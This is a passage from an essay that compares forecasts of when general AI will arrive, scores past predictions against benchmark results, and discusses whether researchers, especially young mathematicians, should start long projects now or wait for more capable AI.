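By then superforecasters expected faster progress on METR's time horizons than experts did. They expected an AI to succeed 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Even 2028 may prove too late, since by the benchmark estimate that Naam uses, OpenAI's newest model had an 80% horizon of around nine hours in autumn 2026, though its agents did far worse on real research jobs.

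The panel also forecast the longest 80% horizon any AI would reach by the end of 2026, and all three groups' medians were between 3 and 3.5 hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That was already close to the year-end medians, and a little below the four hours that Naam uses.

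The panel is still cautious about general AI. The institute's definition requires a commercially available system that beats 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, and superforecasters said 2047.

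The 2050 date leaves out the other 20%. For an even chance overall, the date has to cover

$$\frac{0.5}{0.8} = 62.5\%$$

of the cases in which general AI arrives this century. Experts put 50% of those cases before 2050 and 75% before 2065, so 62.5% falls at around 2057.

The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct one of its early results. It had asked panelists what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, and it reported the answers as probabilities. But a panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate could still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid, and that answer would have been reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. After critics including titotal pointed this out, the institute changed the wording in *Introducing LEAP*. Its later question about general AI avoids the problem by asking directly for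 a probability.

### Scoring the recent forecasts

Todd's scoring is useful partly because he includes his own forecasts, about half of which underestimated AI progress. In a March 2025 article, he argued that general AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and critics accused him of believing company hype. When he checked the article's informal projections in October 2026, about three were on track and three or four had been too low. He also joined LEAP in August 2025 and made five formal forecasts that he could score. The outcomes of three fell within his stated range, and AI was far ahead of the other two.

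But some forecasters did quite well. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) collected predictions from 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the median forecasts with the results. The table includes tests of mathematics (FrontierMath), simple computer use (OSWorld), cybersecurity (Cybench) and programming (LiveCodeBench Pro).

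| Test and date | Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |

Epoch AI's figure for FrontierMath matches the 40% that Todd gives for the end of 2025, but it also makes his claim that almost everyone underestimated AI look too strong, because the AI Digest respondents predicted it almost exactly. Todd made his own forecast at least seven months after they did, yet he expected a lower score for a date a year later. He says he wasn't sure in 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. He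 also says he didn't fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Only his revenue forecast may prove too high. He expected the leading AI companies to be bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $225 billion by the end of 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion by July. But even the companies underestimated their sales. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, a copy of Todd's March 2025 article, cited Anthropic's projection of $34.5 billion for 2027 as a reason to doubt that general AI was so close. By September 2026, Anthropic's annual rate was almost twice that.

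People who expected very fast progress have forecast AI's abilities most accurately. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. At that pace, something the scenario placed two years after its publication would happen about three to ten months late. He also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that whatever company leaders say will happen in six months usually takes six to 18 months.

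A simple count of hits and misses makes the leaders look much worse. In August, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) found that only one of five settled public predictions had come true. The correct one was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The site picks the most publicized predictions, and it counts a prediction as wrong even if it comes true a few months late. Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 was wrong for the world as a whole, but by January 2026 the head of Claude Code was saying that AI wrote nearly all of Anthropic's code.

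The people who were best at predicting AI benchmarks have no similar advantage yet at predicting its economic effects. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, says people who predicted that AI would improve very fast were clearly right, which makes it more puzzling that growth and employment have changed so little. Todd, like most forecasters, had expected little effect on either by now.

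### Current dates for general AI

Forecasts on websites change faster than survey results because people can update their answers at any time. On Metaculus, a question written by Anthony (2020) asks when "general AI" will arrive. In July 2026 the median forecast was November 2030, compared with June 2033 nine months earlier. Between June and July 2026, the median for "weakly general AI", an easier target, moved from June 2028 to September 2027. About 1,800 people have made forecasts on each question.

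Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the criteria for the harder question. They require a single system that can pass a two-hour Turing test involving text, images and audio. It must also be able to assemble a complicated model car with robotic hands, so a system that couldn't control them would fail even if it were brilliant at AI research. The criteria don't require the system to do anyone's job, so general AI in this sense might arrive well before general AI as LEAP defines it.

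Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a much smaller poll of 103 published researchers, which the website Cybernews ran in October 2026. The poll defined general AI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it was not trained for, at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said general AI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years.

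| Who answered | What has to exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines that could take over every occupation | 2098 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AI that beats most professionals at 90% of non-physical tasks | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
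| Metaculus users, July 2026 | AI that passes a hard Turing test and several other tests | November 2030 |
| Cybernews poll, October 2026 | AI that matches a well-trained person across many tasks | Three to five years away |

Some of these differences come from who answered and when, but definitions also matter a lot. The Cybernews poll also shows that doubts about current methods, like those in the AAAI survey, don't imply a late date. More than half of its 103 respondents said general AI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and two-thirds said it exists or will arrive within five years, so at least 19 gave both answers.

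FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) shows on one chart how 15 forecasts have changed since about 2023, including those of Kokotajlo, Hassabis, Cotra, Erdil and Metaculus. The chart runs from 2026 to 2046 and makes changes of mind easy to see, but its title refers to automating all cognitive labor and its caption to most of it. The difference matters because the last few percent could take many years and might include much of what researchers do.

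### How far to trust the forecasters

Fifteen forecasts that roughly agree are weaker evidence than they seem if the forecasters talk to one another. In FutureSearch's chart, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen all worked on *AI 2027*, and FutureSearch helped with it. If $n$ forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of their errors is $\rho$, their average is only as good as that of

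$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, fifteen people are worth fewer than two. Large surveys don't escape this. Even with a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,580 researchers in the December 2024 survey would be worth about ten, and their answers on mathematics suggest that many of them shared the same mistake.

Company leaders' incentives to sound confident are a weaker reason to doubt their forecasts than they were in 2024. Most of the leaders turned out to be only slightly too optimistic about what AI could do, while people with much less to gain were too pessimistic. The leaders' incentives are still a good reason to ask for evidence, especially for claims that nobody outside their companies can check.

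It is harder to know whether skill at short forecasts carries over to long ones. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as well as ordinary forecasters could predict events 60 days ahead. LEAP's date of 2050 is almost 30 times as far away as 300 days. AI may not help much with long forecasts yet. An AI won the Metaculus Cup, a general forecasting contest, in September 2026, but Alexander (*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, 2026) says researchers still have to find out how quickly AI's forecasting skill fades on less conventional questions.

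Errors in the short forecasts are an uncertain guide to correcting the long ones. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and it reached 94% in about a quarter of that time. If general AI also took a quarter of the time that LEAP's experts expect, it would arrive in about 2032 instead of 2050. But the same correction would have been badly wrong for employment, where most forecasters expected little change and were right. General AI as LEAP defines it falls between the two cases. Like a benchmark score, it doesn't depend on adoption, but it requires AI to do nearly everything in every office job, including tasks that no benchmark covers.

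Critics also complain that forecasts swing with each new model. In 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier. The Metaculus forecast moved by almost ten months between June and July. Changing a forecast is sensible when there is real news, but the changes should not be predictable, because a forecaster who expects to give an earlier date next year should give it now. In the AI Impacts surveys, the median date for AI that can do every task was 2061 in 2016 and has moved earlier three times in a row since. If each move were equally likely to go either way, that would happen one time in eight, so it is only weak evidence that researchers react too slowly.

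OpenAI's o3 provides a small test of whether forecasters overreact to new results. OpenAI announced the model in December 2024, while the AI Digest survey was still open, and said it had scored 24% on FrontierMath. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that this already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. People who answered afterwards gave much higher forecasts, and the combined median of 40% was almost exactly right.

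## Is research worth starting now if general AI may arrive soon?

A student choosing a thesis topic in 2026 has to decide before knowing which forecast is right. If the thesis takes five years and general AI arrives in two, an AI may answer the thesis question long before the student does. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed this problem in a passage on philosophy "with a deadline" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

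Bostrom argued that a discovery makes information available earlier, so its value is only the value of having the information sooner. Suppose a mathematician had started work on the Navier–Stokes problem in 2015 and solved it in 2025. OpenAI's agents solved it in September 2026, so however important the solution is, the mathematician's ten years of work would only have given it to the world about a year early.

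A small head start can still matter a lot if people use the result at once or if other urgent work depends on it. Bostrom thought that much of pure mathematics and philosophy met neither condition. He therefore suggested postponing some of the eternal questions and "delegating that task to our hopefully more competent successors" (quoted in Haggstrom, 2014, *Superintelligence odds and ends V*). Meanwhile, some of the best thinkers could help make sure such successors exist. He added in a footnote that he didn't want everyone to give up either field.

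At least one leading mathematician has since done roughly what Bostrom proposed. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He expects that AI will very soon be far better than professional mathematicians at the work they do now.

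Haggstrom, a mathematician, found Bostrom's view wise but noticed a puzzle. Two groups had announced proofs of Parisi's conjecture on the same day. Suppose the proof would otherwise have taken another ten years. Neither group sped it up individually, because the other had a proof that day anyway, but together they brought it forward by ten years. The puzzle largely disappears if one values the projects when they start. If each group had an independent 50% chance of success, adding the second raised the chance of a proof from 50% to 75%. That extra 25% chance of saving ten years is worth two and a half years, even if the second group turned out not to be needed.

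A commenter on Haggstrom's post raised a harder problem: nobody knows when a result will be useful. Google's early search engine relied on a theorem that was about a hundred years old. Mathematicians could have found it 50 years later without consequence, but 200 years later would have been too late. This uncertainty is a good reason not to judge research by its immediate uses, but a weaker reason to prove theorems in advance if AI will soon be able to prove them on request. Someone would still have to realize which theorem they needed, though.

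### When waiting gets the result sooner

Astronomers had worked out a precise version of the problem in 1999. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a half-joking paper that took them two days to write, assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. If a calculation would take $N$ months on today's computer, and the researchers wait $s$ months before buying a computer and starting, they finish after

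$$T(s) = s + N\,2^{-s/18}$$

months. Waiting longer increases the first term and reduces the second. The rate at which the total changes is

$$\frac{dT}{ds} = 1 - \frac{N\ln 2}{18}\,2^{-s/18}$$

Waiting helps only if this is negative at $s = 0$, which requires $N$ to be greater than $18/\ln 2$, or about 26 months. For a longer calculation, the best wait is the one that makes the rate of change zero:

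$$s^{*} = \frac{18}{\ln 2}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{N\ln 2}{18}\right)$$

If a calculation would take just over 41 months on today's computers, researchers finish soonest by waiting a year and then starting on a new computer. The new computer needs only 26 months, so they finish about three months earlier than if they had started at once. *Simulations* (2012) uses the same formula but warns that Moore's law, on which the formula depends, is an extrapolation that will fail at some point.

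Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, applied similar reasoning to starships. At 150 kilometers a second, a trip to Barnard's Star would take about 12,000 years, according to the blog Centauri Dreams, and faster ships would overtake the travelers on the way. If the possible speed doubles every century, travelers would arrive soonest by leaving in about 635 years and traveling for 145, according to Kennedy's figures as quoted in Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020). The 145 years come from the same threshold as before, since $100/\ln 2$ is about 144.

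The answer depends heavily on the growth rate. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, found that top speeds doubled about every 15 years from an 1804 steam locomotive to the Voyager 1 space probe. At that rate, there is no point in delaying a trip of less than about 22 years. Kennedy also called it irrational to wait indefinitely for better technology, partly because growth rates can change and leave those who waited worse off.

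Research differs from both cases because people can change tools during a project. Suppose a project would take four years with today's tools, and better AI doubles the speed of work every year. This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured such a trend for whole research projects.

| Plan | Months until the result | Months of work |
|---|---|---|
| Start now and keep today's tools | 48 | 48 |
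| Wait 18 months, then keep the tools of that date | 35 | 17 |
| Start now and adopt new tools as they appear | 23 | 23 |
| Wait a year, then adopt new tools as they appear | 27 | 15 |

A researcher who keeps adopting better tools gets the result soonest by starting now. But waiting a year delays the result by only four months and saves eight months of work. Whether to wait therefore depends on how much the four-month delay matters and what else the researcher could do with the eight months.

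People who start early also learn from doing the work. A commenter on Centauri Dreams had spent a year running a calculation on a $100,000 computer in 1982, and said a $400 home computer could now do it in under two hours, but the commenter had learned from writing and testing the program. If everyone had waited for faster computers, there would also have been no sales of slow ones to pay for the faster ones.

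The same is true of research as a whole, because later work builds on earlier work. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem with a strategy that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had developed by 2023. If those two had left fluid equations to more capable successors, the agents would have had much more to discover. Bostrom allows for this, but it is hard to predict which work AI will build on.

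### Planning for several possible dates

Nobody knows when general AI will arrive, whereas the waiting problem assumes that everyone knows how fast technology will improve. A sensible plan therefore has to consider several dates. Suppose a project takes four years, and general AI would produce the same result one year after arriving. The probabilities below are invented, though forecasters disagree at least this widely.

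| General AI arrives in | Chance | AI has the result in | Years gained by starting now | Chance times gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 40% | Year 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 years | 30% | Year 6 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 15 years | 30% | Year 16 | 12 | 3.6 |

The expected gain is 4.2 years of earlier use. Someone who planned only for the median date, five years away, would expect a gain of 2 years, and someone who planned for the most likely date would expect none.

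This can change the decision. If each year of earlier use is worth $100,000, a project that costs $350,000 is worth doing for 4.2 years of earlier use but not for 2. The researchers can also stop if general AI arrives after two years, which reduces the expected work from 4 years to 3.2.

However, 86% of the expected gain comes from the case in which AI arrives late. The table's figures hold only if nobody else would find the result in those 16 years and it stays useful throughout. If another team would find it by year 6, the expected gain falls to 1.2 years. If instead the result is useful for only five years, the gain is 2.1 years. The possibility that general AI arrives late is a good reason to start long projects that few other people would do, but a poor reason to work on a problem that many teams are already trying to solve.

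The philosopher Toby Ord considers this question for his own work in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). He thinks a book takes about five years to have a real effect and puts the chance that AI transforms the world within that time at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Ord guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it in about half of cases.

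Ord's advice depends on his forecast, which has a median of 2038. Someone who thought there was an 80% chance of transformation within five years would expect the book to keep only 20% of its value. He also told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in August 2026 that work aimed at early dates has the advantage of being more concrete and more neglected. He wants a mix of projects across the field, so one person could reasonably work on an urgent problem while another wrote a book.

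### Research that keeps its value

If general AI comes early, how much a project loses depends on how long the project takes and whether AI could speed it up. The results for four projects differ greatly under the same three arrival dates.

| Project | Expected gain from starting now |
|---|---|
| One year of work that AI could do | 6.8 years |
| Four years of work that AI could do | 4.2 years |
| Ten years of work that AI could do | 1.8 years |
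| Ten years of following patients, which AI can't shorten | 6.8 years |

Short projects are still worth starting because people can use the results before AI would have produced them. A hospital that spends a year comparing two existing treatments can start giving patients the better one next year.

Starting now saves as much time on a ten-year patient study as on a one-year project. If researchers leave the ten-year study to an AI that arrives in year 5, and it still takes ten years, the results come in year 15 instead of year 10. The delay equals the wait for AI, however long the study takes. An AI that arrives in 2031 also cannot measure a glacier as it was in 2027, or take blood from patients before they fell ill. A researcher who expects general AI soon might therefore collect samples and records now and leave most of the analysis for later.

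Some work has to be finished before general AI arrives, such as finding ways to control it and helping governments prepare. Existing AI can help, but people can't safely leave the whole problem to a system they don't yet know how to control. Bostrom wanted the best thinkers to move into this kind of work.

Ord examined when to work on reducing existential risk in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He pointed out that people see distant problems poorly. Someone who spends a decade making one type of AI safer may find that it was the wrong type, or that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway. He thought specific research done too early could easily have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

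But Ord listed several things that are better to do early, including working out which direction to take, learning skills, and recruiting other people. Research that requires a long series of steps may also need an early start, because extra staff can't do step five before someone has finished step four. He was less sure how much this last point mattered.

The surveys Ord used in 2014 gave median dates of 2040 to 2050 for roughly human-level AI, so he recommended developing skills and recruiting people first and doing most of the specialized research later. If general AI is two years away, it is already time for the specialized research, and long training might finish too late to be useful. If it is 15 years away, much of his original advice still applies. People who can't tell which is true have reason to prefer skills they can use on many problems.

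Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher at Anthropic, gave young scientists more urgent advice in August 2025. In *Advice for a (young) investigator* (2025), he worries that someone might spend two hard years on a project that would have taken three days if they had waited two years to start. For that to happen, work would have to become about 240 times faster over those two years, with speed doubling roughly every three months. AI has made some coding tasks and proofs that much faster, but there is no good evidence that it has done so for whole research projects.

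He suggests asking whether a project will still matter on the day it is finished, and whether larger models would make it pointless. Researchers once spent careers designing by hand the features that computers used to recognize images. Larger neural networks then made that work irrelevant. He recommends data sets that others can build on, experiments that are hard to repeat, and methods that work better as AI improves. He also warns against projects that everybody immediately likes, because about ten other teams are probably doing them already. This is good advice regardless of when AI arrives. In the example above, one competing team reduced the expected gain from 4.2 years to 1.2.

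Sohl-Dickstein also favors focused projects in fairly large teams, which can finish them quickly. He admits that this discourages open-ended exploration, and finds that horrifying but probably unavoidable. Giving up exploration seems too pessimistic for anyone who thinks there is a fair chance that general AI is 15 years away, because exploration could still produce useful results in that time.

The talk grew out of a conversation with a graduate student who expected general AI in about three years but planned to finish a PhD in two, take a postdoctoral job and then look for a faculty position. Sohl-Dickstein thought the student's plans should match the forecast. But the plan could be reasonable if three years was only the student's best guess. A PhD is a useful precaution if there is a 30% chance of another 15 years of ordinary academic life. Tsimerman, who is at least as confident about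 AI in mathematics, told students to keep learning because they don't know how the world will turn out.

### What young mathematicians are doing

Many young mathematicians are already reconsidering their careers. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Only 9% said they had become more likely to stay, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey*, which also reports that 77% felt less motivated to do research and 76% expected permanent academic jobs to become harder to get.

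Several respondents described their own version of the waiting problem. One had decided against at least two projects because AI might solve a well-known conjecture after they had spent two months on it. Another said publishing partial results was no longer possible because someone might quickly publish a full solution. Some had become afraid to discuss unfinished work. That could slow research even on problems AI can't solve, because mathematicians often get useful ideas from talking to one another.

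Others were more positive. One respondent got stuck less often with AI's suggestions, though they also missed some obvious ideas that AI hadn't suggested. Another wasn't very worried about AI taking over discoveries, because they mainly wanted to know the answers.

The three MIT researchers who ran the survey describe it as an informal temperature check. They distributed it through colleagues, email lists and group chats, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. Most respondents were in the United States. The question about staying in mathematics measured only the direction of the change, so someone whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% counts the same as someone whose chance fell to 10%. The result therefore can't show how many will leave.

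The timing also matters because the survey opened on September 17, nine days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, when many mathematicians were still upset. But almost everyone answered before OpenAI released its hundreds of papers on October 6. The mood had been better in July, when Understanding AI interviewed more than 20 mathematicians at a conference. Many were optimistic about AI's effect on their own work, at least in the near future.

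Young mathematicians also have to consider what employers and funders will do. One respondent worried that a university could give a professor $2,000 worth of AI use instead of paying $40,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher. A student could therefore be unable to find a job in mathematics even if it is still worth doing. If many leave the field and general AI then takes another 15 years, universities will be short of experienced mathematicians, and training replacements will take most of a decade.
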